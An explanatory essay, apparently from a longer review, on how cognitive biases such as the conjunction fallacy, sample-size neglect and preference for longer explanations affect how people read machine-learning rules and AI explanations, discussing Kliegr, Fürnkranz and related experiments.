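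Three more recommendations apply to sets of rules: removing redundant rules and conditions, grouping similar rules together, and showing the strongest rules first. For the first, Kliegr and colleagues cite an experiment in which people predicted a model's output better when it had two coefficients than when it had eight. The participants did not trust the smaller model more, however.

The next three recommendations require users to do something. Software should make it easy to find knowledge that conflicts with a rule, get users to annotate the rules they select and revisit them later, and let users search for rules instead of scrolling past hundreds. The last recommendation is to teach users about biases, though not as the only measure, because researchers still dispute how well such teaching works.

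### The argument in four steps

Most of these recommendations depend on the same chain of reasoning:

1. People show a certain bias in laboratory tasks.
2. A rule shares the feature that triggers the bias in those tasks.
3. So people who read the rule will show the bias too.
4. So a remedy that reduced the bias in the laboratory will help them.

The chain can break at any step, and how likely it is to break differs greatly from one bias to another.

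Some of the laboratory effects are large. In a shopping experiment, 48 per cent of participants said they would buy a product when they read its description before its price, but only 22 per cent did when the price came first. Amos Tversky and Itamar Simonson asked people to choose between two microwave ovens, and 43 per cent chose the Panasonic over the Emerson. When the researchers added a more expensive but inferior Panasonic, 60 per cent chose the original one. By analogy, a rule with a confidence of 70 per cent might look better when the software also lists several weaker rules.

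A result from one laboratory is not enough, however, since other researchers have repeated many well-known psychology experiments without getting the same result. The review cites meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, for the findings that people tend to believe statements more after hearing them again and to like things more after seeing them again. But its only experimental evidence for unit bias, the tendency to treat each unit as equally important whatever its size, is one study of how much people eat. Kliegr and colleagues describe one or two experiments for many of the biases and seldom discuss whether other laboratories obtained the same result, so the number of biases they list is little indication of how reliable the findings are.

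Even an effect that replicates may depend on experimental conditions that do not hold when people read rules. The increase in liking is strongest when people see something for less than a second, and a 2017 meta-analysis found that it rises with repetition and then falls. A user who scrolls quickly through a list might see each rule for a fraction of a second, but one who stops to read might not be affected in the same way. An interface designer would need to know how long and how often people look at each rule before predicting the effect.

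### How closely a rule resembles the laboratory task

The analogy is closest for the misunderstanding of "and". In one experiment, people shaded diagrams to show what they thought a phrase joining two groups with "and" meant, and about a quarter shaded the union of the groups instead of the overlap. Rules use "and" in much the same way, so a reader who made this mistake would misjudge which cases a rule covers.

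The argument is much weaker for unit bias. In studies of eating, people ate more of a food when it came in larger pieces, apparently because they took one piece at a time whatever its size. Kliegr and colleagues propose that readers likewise treat each condition of a rule as one unit, and overlook that some conditions predict far better than others. That may be true, but eating and weighing evidence are different activities, and people might count conditions for a reason unrelated to eating, such as having no information about how predictive each condition is.

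The authors acknowledge this weakness. They write that their case for linking each bias to machine learning is "mostly based on authors' experience in machine learning", because they found little research to draw on, and they call experiments with people the critical next step. The links are best read as hypotheses from people who know rule learning well, since the authors themselves don't present them as findings.

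The readers also differ, since Kliegr and colleagues mostly have in mind an "analyst" who uses rule-learning software to explore data, whereas many of the experiments tested people with no special training. Expertise would not make all the biases weaker. People who are better with numbers are less prone to overconfidence, but confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already thinks, seems unrelated to general intelligence. In one experiment it was stronger among people who defined a good argument as one that can be "proved by facts". Kliegr and colleagues' assumption that many data analysts would give the same definition is a guess.

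Clear preferences can also remove an effect. Tversky and Simonson held that irrelevant alternatives have no influence on people who already know what they want. A doctor with a firm idea of what makes a diagnostic rule useful might not show the contrast effect, while an analyst exploring unfamiliar data might. Results from crowdsourced participants could then overstate the problem for the doctor but be fairly accurate for the analyst.

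### What people wrote about the rules

Fürnkranz and colleagues collected some direct evidence about readers in crowdsourcing experiments, where they asked people to compare rules and explain their choices. They found no strong preference for simple rules, and a weak preference for longer ones in some domains. Kliegr and colleagues quote participants' comments to illustrate particular biases.

The participants' comments do not show very clearly which bias was at work. One participant wrote, "An extra group increases the likelihood." The review quotes this remark as possible evidence of three biases: misunderstanding "and", preferring more specific categories to more general ones, and unit bias. Another participant reasoned that anise smells nice and that nice-smelling things usually aren't poisonous. The review uses this comment as an example both of judging by resemblance to a mental image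 and of judging by recognition. Each reading is possible, but the biases have different remedies. Clearer wording should help someone who misunderstood "and", but not someone who understood it and was counting conditions.

A comment can also reflect good judgement. Participants compared a mushroom rule based on a foul smell with a longer one based on veil colour, gill spacing, bruises and rings. Everyone who gave a reason mentioned the smell. This might be due to negativity bias, though the researchers accept that it isn't proof. Every foul-smelling mushroom in the records is poisonous, so the smell deserves the attention. To tell bias from good judgement, an experimenter would need a case in which an unpleasant word predicted poorly and a neutral word predicted well.

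### Whether the remedies would help

Psychologists know less about removing biases than about producing them. Kliegr and colleagues say that biases in how people interpret rules might be reduced by training the user, changing the learning algorithm or changing the display, but they warn that most of the techniques they describe have limited support. Boonprakong and colleagues add that a remedy may wear off, fail in a new context or even make a bias worse.

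Some methods have reduced bias in experiments. When experimenters told people to look for evidence both for and against a hypothesis, the share showing confirmation bias fell from 50 to 27.5 per cent. In an experiment on judgements like those a clinician makes, the information people saw first influenced them less if they took notes on each piece of information before deciding, or sorted the information by how diagnostic it was. Training people about the bias was the least effective of the three methods tested. Training in probability did not cure the confusion of the inverse.

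An experiment with a search engine for health information tested software closer to the kind the review is about. One version asked users to mark each document as for, against or neutral on the question, and another reshuffled some of the documents to counteract the effect of their order. The order effect disappeared in the reshuffled version but persisted in the annotation version. This weakens the case for having users annotate rules, a recommendation that relies partly on the success of note-taking in the clinical experiment. Annotation might still help in other ways, for instance by making people feel accountable for their choices, but there is better evidence that reordering removes order effects.

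Remedies can also conflict. The review suggests adding information to explain unfamiliar conditions, so that readers do not distrust them or rely on recognition alone. For overconfidence it suggests showing less information, because in a sports-betting experiment people neglected useful statistics when they knew the players' names. Kliegr and colleagues therefore advise developers to check that a bias occurs and matters before treating it, and then to check that the treatment is better than doing nothing. They had reason to be cautious, because in an early test with rules, people made more errors when shown counts without percentages than when shown percentages.

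### When a rule of thumb is the right tool

The argument so far rests on the assumption that the biases are a problem. Gigerenzer and others who study what they call ecological rationality would first ask whether a rule of thumb suits the setting where people use it. Daniel Goldstein and Gigerenzer asked people which of two cities had more inhabitants. When participants had heard of only one of the cities, the median participant chose that one 93 per cent of the time. This is usually a good guess because large cities appear more often in the news.

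The same applies in principle to reading a rule. Suppose a reader distrusts the film rule because she has never heard of John Smith. An obscure director may well have made few films, so a rule about him would rest on few cases, and this one rests on two. Her ambiguity aversion would then lead her to the right conclusion, and might also offset any excessive faith in the figure of 100 per cent. Removing the aversion but not the excessive faith could make her judgement worse.

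Kliegr and colleagues accept much of this view. They treat biases as strategies that evolved because they were useful, or as by-products of such strategies, and they note that the recognition heuristic need not harm the interpretation of rules. They argue, however, that biases are likely to influence how people interpret the output of machine learning, because this task is unlike the simple, automatic ones to which the mind is adapted. That is a fair reason to look for errors, but it does not show that any particular shortcut fails, since an unfamiliar task can still contain reliable cues. For example, a researcher can check in the data whether recognition is a reliable cue to a film's rating.

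The two schools also disagree about what counts as an error. According to Boonprakong and colleagues, Gigerenzer disputes that a norm of rationality always exists. For machine learning explanations, whether there is a norm depends on the question the experimenter asks. "How many films support this rule?" has a right answer, so readers are biased if most of them overestimate the number. There is no right answer when readers are asked which of two rules is more plausible, so a preference for longer rules is a bias only if the researcher names a standard that it violates, such as how accurately each rule predicts new cases. Much of the dispute would disappear if studies asked more questions that have right answers.

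### Biases that push in opposite directions

If an experiment finds that people prefer longer rules, information bias, unit bias and the misunderstanding of "and" would each explain the result. If people prefer shorter rules instead, ambiguity aversion or the weak evidence effect could be the reason. Because this list of phenomena can explain either result after the fact, it can't be used to predict which one an experiment will find.

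These effects come from quite different experiments. In a study of information bias, Jonathan Baron and colleagues asked people how worthwhile a medical test would be for deciding which of three diseases to treat. People tended to judge the test worth doing even when no result could have changed the most likely disease, and so the treatment. The weak evidence effect concerns information people already have rather than information they request. In a study of forensic evidence, participants who received evidence weakly supporting guilt became less inclined to think the accused guilty. Ambiguity aversion comes from research on gambling, where people prefer a bet with known odds to one with unknown odds even when the choice depends on irrelevant factors.

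Kliegr and colleagues see the problem and try to separate information bias from the weak evidence effect by the stage of work at which each occurs. When an analyst sets up the software, she decides how many rules to ask for and how long they may be, and information bias may lead her to ask for too much. When she evaluates a finished rule, a condition she knows to be weak may count against it. This distinction is useful because researchers can measure information bias by the settings she chooses and the weak evidence effect by how she rates the resulting rules.

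But they then blur it by conjecturing that information bias, or something like it, also affects people who are only shown a longer rule. They propose a different test for those people, based on whether the reader knows how strong the evidence is. Information bias should make the longer rule more attractive to a reader who doesn't know, while the weak evidence effect should make it less attractive to one who knows that a condition is weak. They add that the two effects might combine.

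This second attempt leaves two gaps. First, Kliegr and colleagues also suggest that people will prefer more information "even if it is obviously not relevant". A reader who can see that a condition is irrelevant has a good idea of its strength, so the proposed distinction is hard to apply in practice. Second, the attempt does not help with ambiguity aversion. A reader who has never heard of John Smith and does not know how well his name predicts ratings might like the rule more because it contains an extra condition, or less because that condition is unfamiliar. Kliegr and colleagues acknowledge that the director's name could work either way, but they do not say which effect should be stronger.

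The overlap also complicates the remedies. The proposed remedy for information bias is to tell readers how predictive each condition is, and in Baron's research, telling people how diagnostic a question was reduced the bias without removing it. But knowing that a condition is weak triggers the weak evidence effect. A designer could therefore replace one bias with the other and, if the two cancelled out, might conclude that neither existed. Another proposal, to leave weak conditions out altogether, is reasonable if the learning algorithm can find an equally good rule without them. But if the rule explains another model that uses the weak condition, deleting that condition makes the explanation less correct.

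An experiment could settle some of this by varying what readers know. Researchers could show everyone the film rule with and without the director, and randomly assign people to three groups. The first would learn nothing about the director, the second would learn who he is, and the third would also learn that his films do only slightly better than average. If information bias dominates, people should favour the longer rule in every group. Ambiguity aversion should reduce preference for the longer rule most among people who know nothing about the director, and the weak evidence effect should reduce it most among those who know that he is a weak predictor. The researchers would have to preregister these predictions, because almost any pattern of results could be explained afterwards by one of the effects on the list.

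### Later reviews of biases in AI-assisted decisions

Later reviewers have mostly started from studies of AI systems rather than laboratory psychology. In *How Cognitive Biases Affect XAI-assisted Decision-making*, Bertrand, Belloum and colleagues (2022) selected 37 papers from a corpus of 285. They found that biases can shape how researchers design explanations and distort the user studies that evaluate them, and that explanations can reduce some biases and worsen others. The finding about user studies is an important addition, since Kliegr and colleagues were mainly concerned with how people read a rule. If participants' preferences and background knowledge distort their ratings of an explanation, high ratings may also mislead its designers.

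According to a summary by Brand (2023), the reviewers found 53 biases in the 37 papers, and they often prefer to call them "explanatory heuristics" because many are neither good nor bad in themselves. This brings them somewhat closer to Gigerenzer's position. Where a paper did not name a bias, the reviewers identified one using existing lists and general knowledge. Their review is closer to real explanations than the 2021 review, but it has a similar weakness, because labelling behaviour after seeing it does not test whether the bias caused it.

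Boonprakong and colleagues review 127 papers on human-computer interaction from 2010 to 2024 and ask for more research that starts from theory. They also mention an argument that most cognitive biases are forms of confirmation bias. If that is even partly right, long lists of biases count some mechanisms several times, and a designer who addresses twenty biases separately may be dealing with far fewer distinct mechanisms.

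*Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems*, the largest and most cautious of these reviews, reports preliminary findings from 229 experimental studies selected from 26,290 records. Its researchers conclude that nobody can yet say which types of explanation are effective across contexts. They also found that experimenters rarely examine psychological factors that could confound their results, and often test general users on decisions that require an expert.

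Some researchers study one bias at a time. Conti and Romeo (2025) review automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, in human–AI collaboration. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI (2025)* is a preregistered study of how people's neglect of base rates (how common each outcome is) interacts with an AI system trained on unbalanced data.

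## Longer explanations and the conjunction fallacy

People sometimes judge a detailed statement more probable than a vaguer one that covers every case the detailed one does, even though it cannot be more probable. This well-known error, the conjunction fallacy, suggests that extra conditions might make a rule more convincing, whereas rule-learning researchers long assumed that readers prefer short rules. Even if extra conditions do convince readers, that would not necessarily mean the readers were wrong.

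### The Linda problem

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman called Linda to 142 students. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students had to say whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. 85 per cent chose the second option.

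Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second statement can't be the more probable one. For any two events A and B,

Pr(A and B) ≤ Pr(A)

Psychologists call this the conjunction rule, and a judgement that breaks it the conjunction fallacy.

Tversky and Kahneman then tried to stop people from making the mistake with "a series of increasingly desperate manipulations". When students rated each statement on a nine-point scale instead of choosing between them, 82 per cent still rated the conjunction higher. The share fell to 57 per cent when the first statement spelled out that the bank teller might or might not be a feminist, and to 56 per cent when students chose which statement to bet on for a $10 prize. The error became a minority response, at 36 per cent, only among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses. Knowing the subject did not help in the same way,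 since doctors who ranked a patient's possible symptoms put a rare symptom combined with a typical one above the rare symptom alone in 91 per cent of cases.

### Why people choose the conjunction

Tversky and Kahneman attribute the error to representativeness, meaning that people judge how probable it is that Linda belongs to a group by how much she resembles its typical member. They asked 88 other students to rank the statements by resemblance, with no mention of probability. Of these students, 85 per cent put "feminist" first, "feminist bank teller" second and "bank teller" last. Across all the statements, the average rankings by resemblance and by probability correlated almost perfectly (0.98). Critics such as Gigerenzer object that "resemblance" is too vague to predict when the error will occur.

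A more exact proposal is that people average probabilities when they should multiply them. Nilsson, Winman and colleagues (2009), in *Linda is not a bearded lady*, proposed a weighted average in which the less probable event counts for more:

judged Pr(A and B) = β × Pr(A) + (1 − β) × Pr(B)

Here A is the less probable event and β lies between 0.5 and 1. Suppose someone gives Linda a 5 per cent chance of being a bank teller and an 80 per cent chance of being a feminist. With β at 0.8, the judged probability that she is both is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.20, four times the judged probability that she is a bank teller. If the two are independent, the correct probability is 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04.

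Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, tested this idea with boxes of marbles, where resemblance could play no role. Their 29 students learned by sampling what share of each box's marbles were solid or striped, then estimated the chance of drawing a given pair from two boxes. About half of the relevant estimates broke the conjunction rule. With more sampling, the students ordered the probabilities more accurately but still overestimated them by about as much, as averaging predicts. However, when people know the separate probabilities only roughly, averaging them can approximate the true joint probability better than multiplying them, as Sundh and Denrell note in *Configurative Weighting as a Two-Plane Approximation of Bayesian Estimates*.

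*What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?* recounts an experiment that counts against the averaging account. Participants read that O. has a degree in violin performance, then chose the most probable of three statements: that O. is an expert mountaineer, that O. is an expert mountaineer and gives music lessons, or that O. is an expert mountaineer and owns an umbrella. People thought O. more likely to own an umbrella than to give music lessons, so averaging predicts that more of them would choose the statement with the umbrella. But 83 per cent of those who committed the fallacy chose the one with music lessons. The fallacy seems to depend on how much the evidence *raises* the probability of the added detail, and a violin degree doesn't make owning an umbrella more likely. This explanation is close to representativeness, but precise enough to test. It can't explain the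 errors with marbles, where no evidence favours either draw, so people may well commit the fallacy for more than one reason.

Other researchers doubt that it is a fallacy. Someone who reads "Linda is a bank teller" beside "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" may infer that the first Linda is not a feminist, since the comparison would otherwise be odd. Experimenters have blocked this inference by adding "a bank teller and not a feminist" as a third option. Fewer people then made the error, but most still did.

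The most important objection for rules concerns the word "and". Hertwig, Benz and Krauss (2008), in *The conjunction fallacy and the many meanings of and*, point out that someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party is inviting both groups, not only the people who belong to both. In their diagram-shading experiment, described in the previous section, 59 people first estimated how many of 100 women like Linda are "bank tellers and active feminists". The average estimate was 59 among the 14 people who then shaded both groups in full, and 10 among the 45 who shaded only the overlap. The 10 was not reliably different from the 7 that another group gave for bank tellers alone. Nearly half of the 59 people had asked the experimenter what "and" meant.

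That explains the effect in this wording, but Hertwig and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the original Linda problem lacks this ambiguity. "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" describes one woman and is hard to read as a list of two groups. Tentori and Crupi (2011), in *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again*, used the same procedure to check people's readings in two new experiments and reported results that contradict the 2008 claims.

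In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) ran a preregistered replication of an earlier frequency version with 1,032 people, each of whom estimated only one kind of group. Out of 100 women like Linda, people guessed on average that 10 were bank tellers and 19 were "bank tellers and feminists". The average was 20 for the clumsier "bank tellers and are feminists", which was chosen to rule out reading the phrase as two separate groups. The effect did not appear for a second character, James, a craftsman from a bohemian family. People guessed that 18 in 100 were Republicans and 15 were Republicans and artists. Misreading "and" is therefore probably not the main cause of the Linda effect, but the effect depends heavily on how the character is described.

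### What an extra condition does to a rule

In the Linda problem, people judge how probable a conjunction is, whereas judging a rule means estimating how probable the *class* is once the conditions hold. A hypothetical collection of 1,000 mushrooms illustrates the difference.

| Conditions of the rule | Mushrooms that match | Edible mushrooms among them | Confidence in "edible" |
|---|---|---|---|
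| Brown spores | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| Brown spores AND broad gills | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Brown spores AND scaly cap | 50 | 15 | 30% |

By the conjunction rule, adding a condition to a rule can't make a random mushroom more likely to meet all its conditions. A mushroom drawn at random has a 20 per cent chance of having brown spores and a 5 per cent chance of having both brown spores and broad gills. But an added condition can raise or lower the rule's confidence, which is the probability that a mushroom meeting the conditions is edible. Compared with brown-spored mushrooms in general, those that also have broad gills are more likely to be edible, and those that also have a scaly cap are less likely to be. It is therefore not a mistake to find the broad-gills rule more convincing than the rule that mentions only brown spores.

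Adding a condition to a rule can never increase its support, the number of cases it covers. A reader who thought that the rule with broad gills matched more than 200 mushrooms would commit the conjunction fallacy in its original form. To detect that error, an experimenter has to ask how many cases each rule matches, not which rule is more plausible.

This limit applies only when the longer rule contains all the conditions of the shorter one, and many of the rules that people compare share no conditions. In the real mushroom records, the rule "foul odor" matches 2,160 mushrooms, while a rule with five other conditions (white veil, close gill spacing, no bruises, one ring, and a silky stalk above the ring) matches 2,192. Both rules are correct for every mushroom they match.

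Hertwig and colleagues also asked one group how probable it was that Germany would raise its tobacco tax and that smoking among adolescents would fall by at least 15 per cent. A second group had to assume the tax rise and judge only the fall in smoking. The average estimates were 26 and 27 per cent, which suggests that many in the first group also took the tax rise as given. This counts as an error in the laboratory, but it is the correct way to read a rule, because a rule's conditions are given.

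Readers may also want more from a rule than a correct prediction. Fürnkranz and colleagues contrast a rule that identifies elephants by their trunks with a description that adds tusks, big ears, grey skin and great weight. The trunk alone is enough to tell an elephant from other animals, but it gives a poor idea of what elephants are like. A company that wants to understand a group of customers may likewise have good reason to prefer a longer description.

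### Testing the preference with learned rules

Fürnkranz and colleagues took rules from four sets of data: the mushroom records, the quality of living in 230 cities, traffic deaths in 146 countries, and the ratings of 2,000 films. They paired shorter rules with longer ones that covered similar numbers of cases and mostly had the same or nearly the same confidence. Crowdsourced workers in the United States, Britain and Canada judged which rule in a pair was more plausible, earning seven cents per judgement. In one pair, both rules predicted that a mushroom was edible. The shorter rule's only condition was a smell of anise, while the longer rule's conditions were broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and brown spores.

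Experiment 1 produced 1,002 judgements on 158 pairs of rules. The researchers measured how preference related to rule length using Kendall's τ, a correlation that depends only on order and runs from −1 to 1. It compares the judgements two at a time. A comparison fits the pattern if the pair of rules with the greater difference in length also drew the stronger preference for its longer rule. τ is the share of comparisons that fit this pattern minus the share that go against it. Without ties, a τ of 0.37 would mean that about 68 comparisons in 100 fitted the pattern, and a τ of 0.20 would mean 60.

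Experiment 2 repeated the task with new screening questions, meant to ensure that workers understood "and" in the logical sense. Some of these questions contained a rule whose conditions could not all be true together, and workers had to prefer the other rule. The researchers reported the new correlations only for mushrooms and cities, where workers in Experiment 1 had preferred longer rules.

| Domain | Rule pairs | τ, Experiment 1 | Failed the quiz | τ, Experiment 2 | Failed the quiz |
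|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 10 | 0.37 | 13% | 0.28 | 44% |
| Quality of living | 36 | 0.20 | 11% | −0.03 | 31% |
| Traffic deaths | 80 | 0.05 | 11% | not reported | not reported |
| Films | 32 | −0.01 | 5% | not reported | not reported |

No domain showed a reliable preference for shorter rules, which counts strongly against the assumption that readers like them. But the evidence that people prefer longer rules is weaker than the correlations suggest. The highest correlation comes from only ten pairs of rules. Each pair received 25 judgements, but 25 people comparing the same anise rule with the same four-condition rule are still judging only one contrast. If a few of the short rules happened to contain an odd condition, people would prefer the longer rules for reasons unrelated to length. Workers also gave several judgements each, and the analysis treated every judgement as a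 separate data point, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

The workers did not see either rule's confidence or support. Longer rules can fit the data more closely, so they usually have higher confidence. A worker could therefore have reasonably guessed that the longer rule was more accurate, but the researchers had deliberately removed this pattern from these pairs. When a later experiment displayed the confidence and support figures, people tended to prefer film rules with higher confidence.

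### Did the workers misread "and"?

Fürnkranz and colleagues conclude from Experiment 2 that people prefer longer rules partly because they misunderstand "and", which leads them to think that a rule with more conditions is more general. This is possible, but the experiment can't establish it.

The number of people who failed the quiz makes the result hard to interpret. Workers could learn from the new questions, since the platform showed them the correct answers afterwards, but the questions also removed 44 per cent of those who tried the mushroom task. Those who remained had noticed a contradiction between conditions, so they were probably more careful readers in general. If people who skim are drawn to whichever rule looks more substantial, removing them would lower the correlation even if nobody had misread "and". A better design would randomly assign workers to receive an explanation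 of "and" or not, and keep everyone in the analysis.

The size of the change is also uncertain. For mushrooms, the correlation fell from 0.37 (250 judgements) to 0.28 (150 judgements), a drop small enough to be chance. The drop for cities is larger and harder to attribute to chance, but the researchers tested only whether each correlation differed from zero, not whether the two differed from each other.

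Fürnkranz and colleagues had already put the word "simultaneously" in brackets above the conditions in Experiment 1, so the original workers had some warning. Even a worker who took "and" to join groups together would have needed another reason to prefer the longer rule. The rule would cover more cases on that reading, but that wouldn't make its prediction more accurate.

One detail does favour the misreading account. Linguists find the two-group reading natural when "and" joins categories of people or things, and less natural when it joins properties of one thing. The conditions for cities were categories, such as European capitals, while those for mushrooms were properties, such as broad gills. As we would expect from this distinction, the correlation disappeared for cities and largely remained for mushrooms. Hertwig and colleagues found something similar when they asked 76 people how many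 of 100 Scandinavians have blond hair, blue eyes, or "blond hair and blue eyes". Only 17 per cent broke the conjunction rule, though here the phrase joined two properties and people gave numbers instead of a ranking. But the film rules also joined categories, and the account does not explain why workers showed no preference for longer film rules in the first place.

### One strong condition may be enough

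In Experiment 4, Fürnkranz and colleagues tested whether the content of the conditions mattered. Separate groups of workers rated how relevant an attribute, such as cap shape, is to whether a mushroom is poisonous, or how strongly a condition, such as an Academy Award, suggests that a film is good or bad. The researchers then compared these ratings with the preferences from Experiment 1.

The relevance of a rule's most relevant condition usually predicted preferences better than the average relevance of all its conditions. For cities the two correlations were close, at 0.31 for the most relevant condition and 0.29 for the average. For mushroom attributes they were 0.27 and −0.11. Relevance made no difference for traffic deaths, perhaps because the conditions were mostly regions of the world, which correlate with accident rates but don't cause them.

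This could explain the appeal of longer rules without a fallacy. A longer rule is more likely to include a condition that the reader considers a good reason, and weak conditions do little harm if the reader ignores them. Readers could then prefer a longer rule even if its conditions were less relevant on average. However, the experiment doesn't separate length from relevance, because it didn't vary one while keeping the other constant. Some of the ratings also came from very few people. The ratings of traffic attributes came from only six workers, after the researchers excluded 70 per cent for giving very short justifications.

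Experiment 5 tested the recognition heuristic, the tendency to favour what one has heard of. Fürnkranz and colleagues estimated how well known each condition was from its Wikipedia PageRank, a score that is higher for pages with many links from other well-linked pages. None of the correlations with plausibility was statistically significant. The researchers found the positive correlations for cities and traffic deaths somewhat encouraging, but these ranged from 0.01 to 0.07, and the strongest-condition figure for films was −0.07. The experiment therefore provides no evidence for a recognition effect and only weak evidence against one. The method could be useful if researchers first check that people recognise the pages with high scores.

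How well the conditions fit together may matter more than how many there are. In earlier work by Paulheim, people tended to trust rules whose conditions belonged to the same subject. They would accept that a city offers a high quality of living if it has been a European capital of culture and is home to many book publishers, but found the rule less plausible if airlines replaced the publishers. This resembles the violinist who gives music lessons, because in both cases people like a detail that the rest of the description supports. However, a condition that repeats what the others already indicate adds little to a rule's prediction, so a condition about airlines might add more information than one about publishers.

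### Longer models take more work to use

A rule that people find plausible may still be hard to apply. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment by Huysmans and co-workers in which people answered questions using decision tables, trees and rules. As the models grew, people answered more slowly, less accurately and with less confidence. A 2016 study of decision trees by Piltaver and co-workers also found a clear relationship between complexity and difficulty.

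In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) varied the complexity of explanations about the food preferences and medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Participants checked whether a recommendation agreed with the explanation. Greater complexity generally made them slower and less satisfied, but its effects on accuracy were less consistent. In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) also asked participants to predict a model's output and to judge what would happen if the input changed. Again, the clearest effect of complexity was to slow participants down.

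These two studies also show why the number of conditions is a crude measure of difficulty. New intermediate concepts, which readers had to work out before applying the rest of the model, slowed people more than extra length did. Fürnkranz and colleagues had argued for such concepts. A flat list needs 16 rules to decide whether an odd number of five switches is on, but a list that defines intermediate steps needs only 8. The shorter list may still take more effort if the reader has to remember the result of each step. Short instructions can also be very hard to follow. Fürnkranz and colleagues borrow a joke in which a driver is told to take every left turn that doesn't lead to a prime-numbered highway or a street named after a president.

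People's preferences vary with what they know. In 2011, Allahyari and Lavesson asked 100 students which of two models they found more understandable. The students preferred larger models for data on labour agreements, a subject they were expected to know something about, and smaller ones for data on prescribing contact lenses. In a 1993 study, medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules as too short and preferred a display that listed the weight of every attribute for and against a diagnosis. An expert who knows that six attributes matter will distrust a rule that mentions only two. Crowdsourced workers who know little about mushrooms can't make that objection, so Experiment 1 provides little evidence about whether experts would share their preferences.

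### Fewer causes, more conditions

In *Simplicity and Probability in Causal Explanation* (2007), the psychologist Tania Lombrozo found a strong preference for simpler explanations in a different kind of task. She asked people to explain an alien's two symptoms, which could have come from one disease that caused both or from two separate diseases that caused one each. People preferred the single disease and needed disproportionately strong evidence to favour the pair. Some who chose an improbable single disease later overestimated how common it was.

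Suppose that one alien in 1,000 has the disease that causes both symptoms, while the two diseases that cause one symptom each occur independently, each in one alien in 20. Those two diseases then occur together in one alien in 400, so they are the more likely explanation. Someone who still prefers the single disease is giving simplicity too much weight. If the separate diseases each affected one alien in 100, they would occur together in only one in 10,000, and the single disease would be more likely.

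Lombrozo's findings need not contradict a preference for longer rules, because they concern a different kind of length. An extra disease is a further assumption about what has happened, and it may be false, whereas an extra condition in a rule is a fact about the mushroom that the reader can check. Someone could consistently want few assumptions and plenty of evidence. Her results therefore bear more closely on explanations that propose hidden causes than on those that list the features of a case.

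### Longer answers from language models

A language model can make an explanation longer without adding a condition, a cause or any other evidence. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed people a model's answers to factual questions with its explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, but the extra length did not make the answers more accurate or help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

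This is better evidence that length misleads people than the experiments with rules, because the question has a right answer. Nobody can say which of two equally accurate mushroom rules should seem more plausible, but it is a mistake to become more confident when accuracy stays the same. The models tested were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed. Better models would justify high confidence more often, but that alone would not stop readers from treating length as a sign of quality.

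Trusting longer explanations more makes some sense with human writers, who usually find it harder to write at length about something they don't know. But a fluent model can produce three paragraphs for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. Steyvers and his co-workers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, as measured from its internal probabilities. People's confidence then came closer to the model's accuracy, and they got better at telling which answers were right.

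## Percentages, counts and base rates

People who use rule-learning software normally see each rule's confidence and support, unlike the workers in Fürnkranz and colleagues' first two experiments. The two figures often favour different rules, and the user then has to decide how much weight to give a high success rate based on little evidence.

### Two out of two, or 900 out of 1,000

People tend to pay too little attention to the number of cases behind a proportion, a bias called insensitivity to sample size. Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated it by asking which of two hospitals, one large and one small, would record more days on which over 60 per cent of newborns were boys. Kliegr and colleagues report that only 22 per cent of participants chose the small hospital and that most thought the two would record about the same number. If the small hospital has 15 births a day and the large one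 45, the small one will exceed 60 per cent by chance on about 55 days a year and the large one on about 25.

Rules present the same problem. Suppose one rule has been right in 2 cases out of 2 and another in 900 out of 1,000. The first has the higher confidence, but two cases are very little evidence. Rule-learning programs often correct for this with the Laplace estimate, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record:

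Laplace estimate = (a + 1) / (a + b + 2)

Here a is the number of correct predictions and b the number of wrong ones. The formula follows from assuming, before seeing any data, that every true success rate between 0 and 100 per cent is equally likely. The last column of the table gives a 95 per cent confidence interval, a standard margin of error around the observed rate.

| Record of the rule | Confidence | Laplace estimate | Margin of error |
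|---|---|---|---|
| 2 right out of 2 | 100% | 3/4 = 75% | 16% to 100% |
| 900 right out of 1,000 | 90% | 901/1,002 = 89.9% | 88% to 92% |

On the Laplace estimate, a rule with a perfect record needs eight matching cases to overtake the second rule.

Psychologists distinguish the strength of evidence (here, a rule's confidence) from its weight (here, the rule's support). Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky found that people were most overconfident when strength was high and weight was low, as with a glowing letter of recommendation from someone who barely knows the candidate. A rule that was correct in two out of two cases also has high strength and low weight.

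Software can make the problem worse by giving support only as a percentage. Kliegr and colleagues point out that a support of 1 per cent means 10,000 films in a database of a million but one film in a database of 100. People also tend to judge a sample by the share of the population it covers, although that share hardly affects the sample's accuracy when the population is large.

### Film rules with the numbers shown

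In Experiment 3, Fürnkranz and colleagues tested whether readers of rules neglect sample size. They reused the 32 pairs of film rules from Experiment 1, but told 40 workers how many films each rule matched and how many of its predictions were right. They compared this group with the 40 workers who judged the same pairs without the numbers. Each group gave 160 judgements.

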